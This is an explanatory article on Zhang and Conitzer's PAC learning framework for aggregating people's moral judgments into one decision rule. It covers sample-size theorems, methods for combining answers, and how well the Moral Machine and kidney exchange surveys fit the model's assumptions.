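# Zhang and Conitzer's PAC framework for aggregating moral judgments

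## What problem does the framework pose, and what does it assume?

*A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments* (2019) is a theoretical computer science paper by Hanrui Zhang and Vincent Conitzer of Duke University. It is about how to turn many people's verdicts on particular cases into one general decision rule, and how much data that takes. It combines computational learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs before it can generalise, with social choice theory, which studies how a group can reach one decision from its members' differing views.

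A kidney exchange needs software that matches patients with donors, and someone must decide whether it should favour younger patients even if fewer transplants result. Hardly anyone could write down a full rule for such trade-offs, but most people can judge a concrete case. So the designer collects judgments and fits a rule to them, as researchers did with the Moral Machine website and in a study of kidney exchange. The designer must either pay for answers or make the task entertaining enough that people take part for free. With a budget of 1,000 answers, the designer has to choose whether to ask 1,000 people one question each or ten people a hundred questions each, and also needs to know whether 1,000 answers are anywhere near enough.

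### Learning from one reliable teacher

Zhang and Conitzer start from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the theory's goal as reliable generalisation to the inputs a learner is likely to meet.

In this theory, a case is a list of attributes, such as ten yes-or-no facts about a patient. A rule gives every case one of two labels, such as permissible or impermissible. One unknown rule, c*, is correct. The learner is given only a set of candidate rules, C, that includes c*, and a number of cases with their correct labels. Both these cases and the future ones that the learned rule has to label come at random from a fixed distribution, D.

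A finite sample may omit cases that matter, so the theory allows two kinds of failure. The learned rule may err on a share of future cases up to ε (the "approximately" in PAC), and with probability up to δ, the sample may be so unrepresentative that the rule errs more often than that (the "probably"). If ε and δ are both 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the learned rule is right on at least 95% of future cases.

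When C is finite, the number of labelled cases that suffices is

O(log(|C|/δ) / ε),

where |C| is the number of candidate rules and the O hides a constant factor. The argument is short. A rule that errs on more than a share ε of cases agrees with one random correct label with probability below 1 − ε, and with N of them with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). At most |C| rules are that bad, so the chance that any of them survives all N cases is below |C|·e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ gives N = ln(|C|/δ)/ε. After that many cases, the learner can pick any rule that fits all the labels.

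Suppose there are ten yes-or-no attributes and every candidate rule says "permissible if all of these attributes are present", for some selection of the ten. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 rules. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 199 cases. Twenty attributes make more than a million rules but require only 338 cases, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. Halving the allowed error ε, by contrast, doubles the number of cases.

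### From one teacher to many

All of this assumes a teacher who knows the correct rule. Zhang and Conitzer replace that teacher with a crowd of people, called agents, who each have a slightly wrong idea of the rule. They define the new problem, PAC judgment aggregation, in four steps.

1. Some rule c* in C is correct. The algorithm does not know which.
2. Each of m agents has a personal rule, also in C. The personal rules are independent draws from a noise model ν, which specifies, for every possible correct rule, how likely each distorted version of it is.
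3. Each agent receives ℓ random cases from D and labels every one of them by their personal rule.
4. An algorithm takes all ℓm answers and outputs a single rule h. It must ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, h and c* disagree on at most a share ε of cases.

Without noise, every personal rule equals c*, so a second agent provides no information that the first could not, and the problem reduces to ordinary PAC learning.

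The definition needs a way to express how wrong a personal rule is. Zhang and Conitzer use the distance between two rules, which is the probability that they label a random case differently:

d(c, c′) = Pr[c(x) ≠ c′(x)], for a random case x from D.

If three attributes, x1, x2 and x3, are each present half the time, independently of the others, then the rules "x1" and "x1 and x3" disagree only when x1 is present and x3 is absent, so the distance between them is 1/4. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, as distances on a map do. It also depends on the distribution D, so two rules that express deeply different moral principles count as close if the cases on which they disagree are rare.

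After giving the general definition, Zhang and Conitzer restrict C to be finite for the rest of the paper and require the algorithm to output c* itself rather than a rule close to it. They also assume that any two different rules disagree with positive probability, so a finite C has a smallest distance, α, between different rules. Once ε is below α, the only rule within ε of c* is c* itself, so exact recovery is the original requirement with a small enough ε.

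This requirement can still greatly increase the number of cases needed. In the ten-attribute example, with each attribute present half the time, the rule that requires all ten attributes and a rule that requires only nine of them disagree on one case in 1,024. Replacing ε with 1/1,024 in the calculation above gives roughly 10,200 cases instead of 199, even with a perfect teacher. The additional 10,000 only separate rules that disagree on at most one case in twenty. A designer with a limited budget might reasonably decline to collect them, so the requirement is best read as a choice that keeps the mathematics simple.

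### Three people and nine answers

To show why the problem needs a model at all, Zhang and Conitzer give a small example. Alice, Bob and Charlie each judge three cases with three attributes. The candidate rules are conjunctions, which label a case 1 if every attribute on some list is present and 0 otherwise. Here are the nine answers, arranged by case:

| Case (x1, x2, x3) | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Majority label |
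|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each person's answers are consistent. Alice's fit the rule "x1", Bob's fit "x1 and x3", and Charlie's fit either "x2" or "x1 and x2". The problem is to decide which rule should represent the three of them.

One option is to pool the nine answers and choose the conjunction that contradicts the fewest. That is "x1", which contradicts two answers, because Bob and Charlie both answered 0 on (1, 0, 0). The next best rules, including Bob's, contradict three.

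Another option is to take the majority label on each case and then find the conjunction that contradicts the fewest of those four labels. "x1", "x2", "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3" tie with one contradiction each, so the outcome depends on how the designer breaks ties.

No conjunction fits all four majority labels. A conjunction that accepts (1, 0, 1) cannot require x2, and one that accepts (1, 1, 0) cannot require x3. A conjunction that accepts both can therefore require at most x1, so it must also accept (1, 0, 0), which the majority rejects. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss (2016) recounts a court case with the same problem. One judge finds both a contract and a breach, another finds only the contract, and a third finds only the breach. Majorities therefore affirm the contract and the breach, but a majority denies the liability that follows from the two together. Alice, Bob and Charlie's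 votes match the judges' exactly, because a conjunction accepts (1, 0, 0) if and only if it accepts both (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

More data from the same three people would not help. Even if they labelled all eight possible cases by their own rules, the majority labels would follow "x1, and either x2 or x3", which is still not a conjunction.

Social choice theorists usually respond to such conflicts by listing properties a good method should have and asking which methods have them. Zhang and Conitzer instead treat the problem statistically, assuming that there is a correct rule and that personal rules are noisy copies of it. One method is then better than another if it finds the correct rule with fewer people or fewer answers.

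### Mistaken rules and mistaken answers

The framework's most distinctive assumption is that errors come from mistaken rules, which people apply without slips. Suppose that "x1" is the correct rule and that all eight cases are equally likely. Bob, who follows "x1 and x3", is wrong on a quarter of cases, always those with x1 but without x3.

Most earlier work on learning from noisy labels treats error differently. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, study paid workers who each have a hidden personal error rate below one half. A worker with an error rate of 1/4 gets each case wrong with probability 1/4, independently of the other cases. (Asking about the same case twice does not help, since the worker repeats the same label.) This worker is wrong as often as Bob, but the errors fall evenly over all kinds of case. The correct rule disagrees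 with 1/4 of the worker's answers on average, while a rule at distance d from it disagrees with 1/4 + d/2. The correct rule therefore fits best in the long run, and the designer can learn it from a single error-prone worker, given enough different cases. Bob's answers, by contrast, fit "x1 and x3" perfectly and "x1" only three quarters of the time, so even ten thousand questions to Bob would bring the designer no closer to the correct rule, only to Bob's.

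The recruiting strategies therefore differ. Heinecke and Reyzin want to pay for as few labels as possible. Their algorithm has many workers vote on a small set of cases to get reliable labels, uses those labels to find the best workers, and gives them most of the work. This can save many labels, because in the standard bound for this kind of noise the number of labels grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. That factor is 4 at η = 0.25 and 100 at η = 0.45. Under Zhang and Conitzer's assumptions, the same strategy would return the best worker's personal rule, including its mistakes. Heinecke and Reyzin describe the two settings as similar. The data are similar, since both settings involve many people and two possible labels, but the comparison leaves out the difference in assumptions that determines whom to ask.

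Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, come closer, because their labellers also follow whole rules of their own. They assume some share of the crowd is perfect and assume nothing about the rest. If clearly more than half are perfect, their algorithm needs only a constant number of labels for each example that ordinary PAC learning would use, and it asks each person about a single case. If the share is lower, the algorithm also needs a few answers from an expert who is always right, and one such answer is enough when the share is 40%.

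Both assumptions look doubtful for moral questions, because it is hard to say who the perfect judges are and harder to find an expert whose verdict settles the matter. Zhang and Conitzer need neither, and their model allows that no agent may hold the correct rule. They instead make assumptions about the people whom Awasthi and colleagues leave unconstrained. These people's errors must be independent from person to person and must follow a noise model that leaves some trace of the correct rule. Awasthi and colleagues point out that if all labellers share the same slightly wrong rule, their answers contain nothing that would expose the mistake. The four-step definition allows such a noise model, but Zhang and Conitzer's theorems exclude it through extra conditions on ν.

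In their setting, the designer also knows who gave which answer. Zhang and Conitzer say that an algorithm should use this information. Neither method in the example does, since both would give the same result if someone erased the names from the table.

### Is there a correct rule?

Many readers will object to the assumption that a moral question has a correct answer and that people's opinions are noisy copies of it. Zhang and Conitzer respond in a footnote that whether a correct rule exists is a matter of philosophical debate, which they will not resolve. They write that people can use the method without believing in a correct rule, and that the rule may be "merely a useful fiction" that lets the analysis proceed.

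They take this attitude from voting theory. Elkind and Slinko (2016), in *Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, trace the idea to medieval church elections, where the electors believed that God knew the best candidate and that the vote revealed God's will. The Marquis de Condorcet gave it mathematical form in 1785, treating an election as a search for the best decision by voters who can make mistakes. If each of 101 voters independently picks the better of two options with probability 0.6, the majority picks it with probability of about 0.98. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, apply the same view to elections with more options. They treat each vote as a noisy perception of a correct outcome and use a model of the noise to find the outcome that best explains the votes. This approach can show which patterns of error a voting rule suits, even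 to someone who does not believe that elections have correct winners.

The fiction doesn't even require moral truth. Zhang and Conitzer's main result on pooled answers requires personal rules to be closer, on average, to c* than to any other rule in C. When that holds, c* is the candidate rule with the smallest average distance from people's personal rules, so someone who denies that there are moral facts can still want to find it.

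The noise model must be accurate whether or not c* is a fiction, because a designer who is wrong about how people's rules are distributed has no guarantee. Suppose that half of a population sincerely holds the rule "x1" and the other half holds "x2". The model can represent this population only by treating at least half of its members as mistaken. Since the two rules are equally close to the average person, the algorithm cannot determine which half to treat as mistaken, however many answers it receives.

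## How many people and how many answers are enough?

The further a population is from such an even split between two rules, the less data a designer needs. Zhang and Conitzer make this precise for two general methods of combining answers and for a third method that works for only one kind of rule.

### Pooling all the answers

The pooled error minimiser is the rule in C that contradicts the fewest answers, regardless of who gave them. Theorem 1 states two conditions under which this rule is very likely to be c*. In both, p is a random agent's personal rule.

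The first condition is that p is closer on average to c* than to any other rule c′, by a gap of at least α:

E[d(c*, p)] ≤ E[d(c′, p)] − α.

We write α for this gap and d_min for the smallest distance between two different rules in C. The gap is at most d_min, and the two are equal when there is no noise.

The second condition limits how much people differ from one another. For every rule c′, the distance d(c′, p) must be sub-Gaussian with parameter β. Roughly, it strays from its average no more than a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation β would:

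E[exp(λ(d(c′, p) − E[d(c′, p)]))] ≤ exp(β²λ²/2) for every real λ.

This condition excludes nobody, because any quantity between 0 and 1 satisfies it with β = 1/2. If no personal rule is further than γ from c*, it holds with β = γ. Under both conditions, the pooled error minimiser is c* with probability at least 1 − δ, given

m = O(β² log(|C|/δ) / α²) people and ℓm = O(log(|C|/δ) / α²) answers in total.

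The proof separates the error from asking each person about a limited number of cases from the error from asking a limited number of people. Suppose a rule contradicts 24% of the collected answers. If the same people judged endless further cases, the figure might settle at 22%, and for the whole population it might be 23%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. With large enough samples, it makes each of the two errors likely to stay below α/6. When all these bounds hold, every rule's measured share is within α/3 of its true value. In the whole population, c* has a lower share than every rival by at least α. Sampling can raise the share for c* by at most α/3 and lower a rival's by at most α/3, so c* still leads by at least α/3. Each of the |C| rules has two errors, so 2|C| bounds could fail, and the sample sizes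 keep the chance of each failure to at most δ/(2|C|).

Zhang and Conitzer's proof uses 72β² ln(4|C|/δ)/α² people and 18 ln(4|C|/δ)/α² answers. They give no numerical example, so the sample sizes in the rest of this section are calculations from their constants and inequalities.

Take 1,024 rules, any two of which disagree on at least 30% of cases, and people whose personal rules are all within 10% of the correct one. Each personal rule is then at most 0.1 from c* and at least 0.2 from every rival, so α = 0.1 and β = 0.1. With δ = 0.05, about 20,400 answers suffice, from 815 people who give 25 answers each. A perfect teacher would need to label only 34 cases. (The personal rules in this example must lie outside C, since a rule in C within 10% of c* can only be c* itself. The definition of the problem doesn't allow that, but the proof of Theorem 1 does.)

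Asking each person for more answers does not reduce the number of people needed below 815. But with more people, each person can give fewer answers. One answer per person is enough if there are O(log(|C|/δ)/α²) people (Corollary 1, obtained by setting β = 1/2). In the example, that is again about 20,400 answers, but from 20,400 people.

The bound above overstates how many people are needed when each person answers once, because its proof controls two errors separately. With one answer per person, all the answers are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality can be applied directly to the lead of c* over each rival. This gives 2 ln(|C|/δ)/α², which is just under 2,000 people. The designer then recruits about two and a half times as many people as the 815 above, but collects only a tenth as many answers.

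Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, find the same pattern without assuming a correct rule. They ask how far a predictor's average error on the collected answers can be from its average error over the whole population. With many people, their bound is close to a multiple of

√((W/ℓ + B) / m),

where W measures how much the error varies between answers from one person, and B how much it varies between people. More answers per person shrink only the W term, so with a fixed number of people some error remains however long the questionnaire is. For a fixed total of answers, the bound is smallest when each person gives one.

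So a designer who pools answers and can collect 1,000 of them should ask 1,000 people one question each, unless recruiting people is expensive. By the direct calculation, 1,000 answers are enough to pick the correct rule out of 1,024 when the gap is 0.15, but not when it is 0.1.

The gap can be much smaller than either. In the earlier example of conjunctions over ten attributes, d_min is 1/1,024, so α is at most that, and Theorem 1 gives a bound of more than 213 million answers. With a perfect teacher, the figure was 10,200. Some of the increase arises because Theorem 1's bound is loose. If workers err at random with probability η, a rival at distance ε has a gap of ε(1 − 2η). Theorem 1's bound then grows with 1/ε², whereas the classical bound that Heinecke and Reyzin use for such workers grows with 1/ε. Much of the rest comes from requiring exact recovery of c*. If the designer would accept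 any rule within 5% of c*, the same proof works with the gap measured only against rules more than 5% away.

### Learning each person's rule first

The "majority of learned rules" method uses the information about which agent gave each answer. For each agent, it finds the rule in C that best fits that agent's answers, and it then decides every case by a majority vote of these rules. Both general methods have counterparts in current practice. According to *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), a paper on collective ranking rules, AI developers pool raw answers to fit one collective model, while "virtual democracy" systems learn individual rules and simulate a vote.

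Theorem 2 applies when the number of different possible cases, |D|, is finite and d_min is positive. It also requires that on every single case, a random agent agrees with c* with probability at least 1/2 + θ, for some θ > 0. The method then recovers c* with probability at least 1 − δ, given

m = O(log(|D|/δ) / θ²) people and ℓ = O(log(|C| log|D| / (θδ)) / d_min) answers from each.

The proof has two stages. First, because people apply their own rules without error, ordinary PAC learning recovers each person's rule exactly if ℓ is large enough. Then Condorcet's argument about majorities applies to each case, and the log|D| term ensures that the majority is right on all cases at once.

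To compare the two methods, suppose again that there are the same 1,024 rules and 1,024 possible cases. Nine people in ten hold the correct rule, c*, and the others hold other rules from the list, so θ = 0.4. Any rival rule disagrees with c* on at least 30% of cases, and on those cases at least 90% of people side with c*. The gap is therefore at least 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly shows that 345 people giving one answer each are enough for pooling, and 34 people giving 48 answers each are enough for the majority of learned rules. The second method uses about a tenth of the people but nearly five times as many answers (1,632), which suits a designer who can find only a few willing or qualified judges.

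Zhang and Conitzer see another advantage in the vote. Pooling needs a positive gap α, which some noise models do not give, whereas d_min is always positive. Their example is a noise model that turns each rule into another fixed rule, so that everybody holds the same wrong one. But the vote fails in this example too, because everyone is wrong wherever the shared rule differs from c*, so θ cannot be positive. In general, the calculation in the last paragraph shows that α is at least 2θ·d_min, so Theorem 1 applies whenever Theorem 2 does.

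The converse is false, because pooling can tolerate a few cases on which most people are wrong, provided that no candidate rule differs from c* mainly on those cases. It can also handle personal rules outside C, which the first stage of the other method could not find. On these results, learning people's rules separately has the advantage of needing fewer people, but it does not work under weaker assumptions.

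Majority voting can also protect against wrong assumptions about how people slip. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, consider m people labelling each case. They compare fitting a rule to the majority labels, as in one option for Alice, Bob and Charlie, with fitting it to every individual label. If the designer's model of people's errors is right, the variance of the fitted rule falls in proportion to 1/m with individual labels, but only to 1/√m with majority labels. Going from 10 to 40 people per case thus cuts the variance to a quarter with individual labels and to a half with majority labels. If the model is wrong, extra people may not reduce the variance at all with individual labels, but they still reduce it at the same rate as before with majority labels. The theory assumes that all labellers share one linear rule and err only by slips, so the protection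 does not extend to labellers who hold mistaken rules.

### A pass/fail exam

A designer who knows the form of the rule sometimes needs far less data. Zhang and Conitzer show this for linear rules, which give each attribute a weight and label a case by the sign of the weighted sum.

Their example is an exam with n true-or-false questions. A case is a completed exam, and a rule is an answer key. In the simplest version, every question is worth one point, and an exam passes if it has more right answers than wrong ones. Nobody knows the correct key. Each of m judges has a copy that may contain errors and reports only "pass" or "fail" for each exam. For each question, a judge's key contains the correct answer with probability 1 − η and the result of a coin flip otherwise, so it is wrong with probability η/2. With 11 questions and η = 0.5, each answer in a judge's key is wrong with probability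 1/4, and about 4% of judges have the whole key right.

Algorithm 1 fills in its key one question at a time. It enters "true" for a question if exams that answered "true" received more favourable verdicts than exams that answered "false". Formally, entry i is the sign of the sum of x_i·y over all verdicts, where x_i is the exam's answer to question i and y is the verdict on that exam, both coded as 1 or −1. The algorithm ignores which judge gave which verdict, contrary to Zhang and Conitzer's advice.

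A single question decides the verdict only when five of the other ten answers match the judge's key and five don't, which has probability 252/1,024, or about 0.25, when exams are random. A judge whose key has "true" for that question therefore passes 62% of exams with the answer "true" and 38% of those with "false". Averaged over all judges, including those whose key has the wrong answer, the figures are 56% and 44%. With more questions, the chance of an even split falls in proportion to 1/√n. The number of verdicts needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse square of that correlation, so here it grows in proportion to n/(1 − η)². Getting all n entries right at once takes an extra factor of log n.

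This is the content of Theorem 3, which gives

m = O(ln(n/δ) / (1 − η)²) people and ℓm = O(n ln(n/δ) / (1 − η)²) answers.

The attributes must be independent of each other and share one symmetric distribution without very heavy tails. For n = 11, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the proof's constants give 439 judges with 17 verdicts each. The general theorems also apply to this exam, but with much larger numbers:

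| Method | Growth of total answers with n, as stated by Zhang and Conitzer (without logarithms, except in the first row) | Total for 11 questions, from the proofs' constants |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | n log n | 7,463 |
| Pooled error minimiser | n² (should be n³) | about 169,000 |
| Majority of learned rules | n^3.5 | about 344,000 |

The n² for pooling rests on Proposition 2, which puts the gap α at the order of (1 − η)/√n. For any fixed amount of noise this appears to be a mistake. Two keys that differ on one question disagree only about nearly tied exams, which make up a share of order 1/√n. But the judges are themselves almost evenly divided on those exams, because errors elsewhere in their keys usually settle the verdict. By the paper's own Proposition 3, they favour the correct verdict there by a margin of order (1 − η)/√n. The gap is the product of the two, of order (1 − η)/n,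 and the total for pooling becomes n³. The order of the three methods stays the same. (All three totals are amounts that suffice, and the general methods may do better in practice than their guarantees.)

Algorithm 1 needs few answers because it assumes that attributes are independent. Real attributes are often correlated; older patients, for instance, tend to be sicker. An attribute that counts against a patient can then be associated with favourable verdicts, because it usually occurs with others that count in the patient's favour. When this happens, the algorithm gets the attribute's sign wrong, a problem that pooling avoids.

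Theorem 4 extends the approach to whole-number weights between −d and d and to normally distributed attributes with unequal spreads. In this setting, Algorithm 2 recovers the weights up to a common factor with the same growth in n, but the number of answers in the proof also grows with about the tenth power of d.

### Could fewer people be enough?

Theorem 5 shows that, in the exam setting, no algorithm can use substantially fewer people than the number given in Theorem 3. Suppose the designer could read every judge's key, which is the most that any number of verdicts could reveal. The best method would then be a majority vote on each question. The chance that this vote is wrong on a given question shrinks no faster than about exp(−m(1 − η)²/2), up to a constant factor, and it must fall to around δ/n for the whole key to be right. So m must be at least of order log(n/δ)/(1 − η)², which matches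 Theorem 3 up to a constant.

The constant makes a large difference to how many judges are needed. With 11 questions, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, an exact calculation shows that 23 readable keys are enough, compared with the 439 judges above. If each judge gives one verdict, Hoeffding's inequality shows that Algorithm 1 needs no more than 713 judges. The designer could instead learn each judge's whole key from 60 verdicts and then take a vote on each question, which requires 29 judges and 1,740 verdicts.

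This last method differs from a majority vote among the learned rules only in that the vote among the keys is taken on each question rather than on each completed exam. Three in four judges are right on every question, but they split about 57 to 43 on a nearly tied exam. Combining people's weights directly can therefore work better for linear rules. *The End Justifies the Mean* studies this option for ranking rules, in a setting where the designer collects enough answers from each person to learn their weights precisely.

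Theorem 6 gives a lower bound of order n/(1 − η)² on the total number of answers, but only when each person gives one answer. The bound holds because the correct key contains n bits, and one verdict from a new judge provides only about (1 − η)² of a bit about it. The bound is within a logarithmic factor of the one in Theorem 3, and Zhang and Conitzer suspect that the gap comes from a limit of their proof technique.

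Zhang and Conitzer prove no comparable result for judges who each give several verdicts. The total number of verdicts must still grow at least in proportion to n, because a pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit. It is still unsettled whether asking each judge more questions could reduce the factor of 1/(1 − η)² due to noise.

### Finding the best rule

These numbers all concern how much data is needed, but a designer with enough data may still be unable to compute the answer. A computer can easily find the pooled error minimiser among 1,024 rules by trying them all, but an exam with 50 questions has about 10^15 possible keys. Algorithm 1 avoids this search by computing only 50 sums.

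For conjunctions, finding the rule that contradicts the fewest answers is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve many other problems that seem intractable. Accepting a rough fit does not help in the worst case. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) prove that even when some conjunction fits 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find a linear rule that fits 51%. Giving every case the more common label already fits at least half. The result also holds with any percentage below 100 in place of 99 and any percentage above 50 in place of 51. It covers the worst possible data, and a crowd that meets the conditions of Theorem 1 may produce easier data. Feldman and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist for conjunctions when each label is wrong purely at random.

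Learning each person's rule separately avoids the difficulty for conjunctions, because each person's answers are consistent and contradictions arise only when several people's answers are pooled. The designer starts with a list of all attributes and deletes any that are absent from a case the person accepted. Bob accepted only (1, 0, 1), so the designer deletes x2, leaving "x1 and x3", which is Bob's rule.

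Even one person's answers can be too hard to fit when the rule is more complex, such as one that accepts a case if it meets all the requirements on at least one of three lists. Zhang and Conitzer point out that no efficient algorithm can learn such rules from a perfect teacher unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. A crowd without noise is equivalent to a perfect teacher, so the same limit applies to learning from a crowd.

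## Do people's moral judgments fit the model?

All of these sample sizes depend on assumptions about people. The two surveys that prompted the framework are a good test of those assumptions. Both ask people to choose between two options, so a case is a pair of options and the label is the person's choice.

### The two surveys

On the Moral Machine website, visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. A session has 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes that kill different groups. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person, to build a policy for such cars. It describes each outcome by 23 attributes, including whether the group is passengers or pedestrians, whether it is crossing legally, and how many members it has of each of 20 types, from pregnant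 women to dogs.

For each person, they fit a list of weights, β. An outcome x is worth β·x plus random noise to that person, who therefore prefers x to another outcome z with probability

Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then average the weights over all 1.3 million people, and the car picks the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten attributes, 30 answers per voter led to the right collective choice among five options 84% of the time, and 100 answers did so 92% of the time. On the real data, the averaged weights gave the same choice between two outcomes as a vote among the individual models in 98% of tests. But this checks only the averaging, because the comparison takes the individual models as given.

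The kidney study is much smaller. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people which characteristics of patients should count. Age came first with 80 mentions, followed by health-related behaviour such as drinking (53) and general health (44). Then 289 other people compared eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Each of the 289 judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

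The researchers pooled these comparisons and used the Bradley–Terry model to give each patient type i a score p_i. In this model, a random respondent prefers type i to type j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties between plans that allow the most transplants. Even so, in simulations it matched patients of the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type.

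The framework describes the basic design of both projects. The kidney study pools its participants' answers. The Moral Machine policy first learns each person's rule, but then averages the rules' weights instead of taking a vote on each case. But both projects allow a person's answers to vary at random, especially when the options are close, whereas Zhang and Conitzer assume that each agent always answers the same case the same way.

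By the framework's standards, 289 people are more than enough for the kidney survey. According to the fitted scores, people split about 60 to 40 on the closest pair, a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. If at least 60% of people support the correct answer for each pair, the majority of 289 randomly chosen people has an over 99% chance of being right on all 28 pairs. It is much less clear that the 40% in the minority on the closest pair were mistaken.

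### Disagreement or error?

Suppose that a share p of the population, more than half, holds rule A, that the rest hold rule B, and that the two rules disagree on a share d of cases. In the long run, A contradicts a share (1 − p)d of the answers and B contradicts pd. The pooled error minimiser is therefore A, with a gap of

α = pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d.

If 51% hold A and the rules disagree on a fifth of cases, the gap is only 0.004. With δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof of Theorem 1 require about 5.7 million answers from 228,000 people. This bound is very loose here, since a direct calculation shows that about 34,000 people giving one answer each are enough. Once the designer has this data, A decides every disputed case and the judgments of the other 49% count as noise, and more data only makes that result more certain.

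Adding compromise rules to C would not help the minority, because A would still have the lowest average distance from people's rules. A's average is (1 − p)d, while the triangle inequality puts the average for any other rule c′ at no less than (1 − p)d + (2p − 1)·d(A, c′), which is larger. A majority vote among learned rules also follows A in every disputed case.

A designer who treats the correct rule as a useful fiction can still want A, since it contradicts people's judgments least often. If a correct rule does exist and people's errors are independent, a 51% majority in a very large population can be strong evidence that the majority is right. Without a correct rule, the 51% are only the larger group, and the designer needs some other reason to let them decide every disputed case.

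A designer who asks each person only one question cannot even tell whether there are two camps. To this designer, the population above looks the same as one in which everybody holds A but answers disputed cases almost at random, agreeing with A 51% of the time. In both populations, a new person's answer to a disputed case agrees with A with probability 0.51.

Two answers per person are enough to distinguish the two populations. In the divided population, anyone who judges two disputed cases takes the same side both times. In the other population, a person does so with probability 0.51² + 0.49², or about one half, so the chance that ten people all do so is about one in a thousand. Asking each person only one question is the best design for pooling a fixed number of answers, but it doesn't collect the evidence that would show whether pooling is appropriate.

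Data on real moral arguments can have the same limitation. For *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) selected 600 contentious posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters judge who behaved badly. If commenters had used only the two main verdicts, the selection rule would have allowed only posts where at least 32% of them chose the less common one.

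Munir and colleagues object to treating such disagreement as noise. They use a language model to score the reasoning in each comment and give better-argued comments more weight, which changes the forum's verdict on 62% of the posts. That figure depends heavily on their rules for turning harm, intent, empathy and apology into a verdict, so it does not measure how often the crowd is wrong. Because they measure disagreement within each post, their data also cannot show whether it comes from lasting moral differences between groups or from mistakes about individual cases.

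A designer who does find two camps could instead average people's weights, as the Moral Machine policy does. This leaves a minority some influence, though less than its share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study two groups, each with weights that all its members share. If the angle between the two groups' weight vectors is φ, the groups disagree on a share φ/180° of cases. With averaging, a 30% minority in this model wins 26% of the disputed cases when the angle is 90°, but only about 13% when it is 150°.

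The majority can do even better by misreporting its weights to cancel out the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. Such misreporting is probably a greater danger in a committee than on a website, because it requires people to know roughly what everyone else will report.

The designer could also pick a person at random and apply that person's rule. Each group then wins its proportional share on average, and nobody gains by lying, but the result depends heavily on chance.

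Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tries something similar with the 289 people's answers. She estimates how weights vary across the population instead of using one set of scores, and treats each person's 28 answers as coming from a single set of weights. Whenever a patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws new weights from this distribution and uses them to rank possible recipients of the donor's kidney. The average rank of the recipients is 3.24 out of 8, compared with 3.66 under the pooled scores and 4.06 with no priorities. Some of this improvement is expected, because the same random weights guide the matching and define the ranks. But the algorithm still matches about 62% of patients, the same as with pooled scores or no priorities, so reflecting divided opinion need not reduce the number of transplants.

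### Errors that most people share

Even when a correct rule exists, a majority can be wrong about it. Suppose that "x1" is correct, but 60% of people hold Bob's rule, "x1 and x3", and the other 40% hold "x1". The two rules are 1/4 apart. On average, people's rules are 0.15 from the correct rule and 0.10 from Bob's. The gap is −0.05, so Theorem 1's condition fails. The theorem's proof applies to Bob's rule instead, and if the designer asks enough people, pooling will almost certainly return the wrong rule.

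In this example the agents are still independent draws from the noise model. Independence can also fail, for instance when many respondents have read the same news report. If the errors of every pair of people have a correlation of 0.1, the average error of a million people varies about as much as that of ten independent people.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed visitors to cancel out. That is reasonable if their errors differ in direction, but a questionnaire can bias everyone's answers in the same direction. The first kidney survey mentioned age as an example of a relevant characteristic, which Freedman and colleagues think probably led more people to name it. A larger sample with the same instructions would have had the same problem. In the second survey, half the participants saw each pair in reverse order, so that any habit of choosing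 the upper patient would cancel out. Randomising can turn a shared error into independent ones if the designer anticipates the error.

Moral prejudice is harder to remove by randomising. Freedman and colleagues note that people often show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject as improper. The patient descriptions in their study omit race, so no rule can use it directly, but other attributes may still carry some of the same bias.

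Someone who regards the correct rule as a fiction might reply that most people cannot be wrong, because the target is the rule closest to their own. This avoids the statistical problem, but the resulting policy would copy any prejudice that most people show. That should bother even a designer who denies that there are moral facts, since the policy may conflict with principles that the same people endorse on reflection.

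### Answers that change

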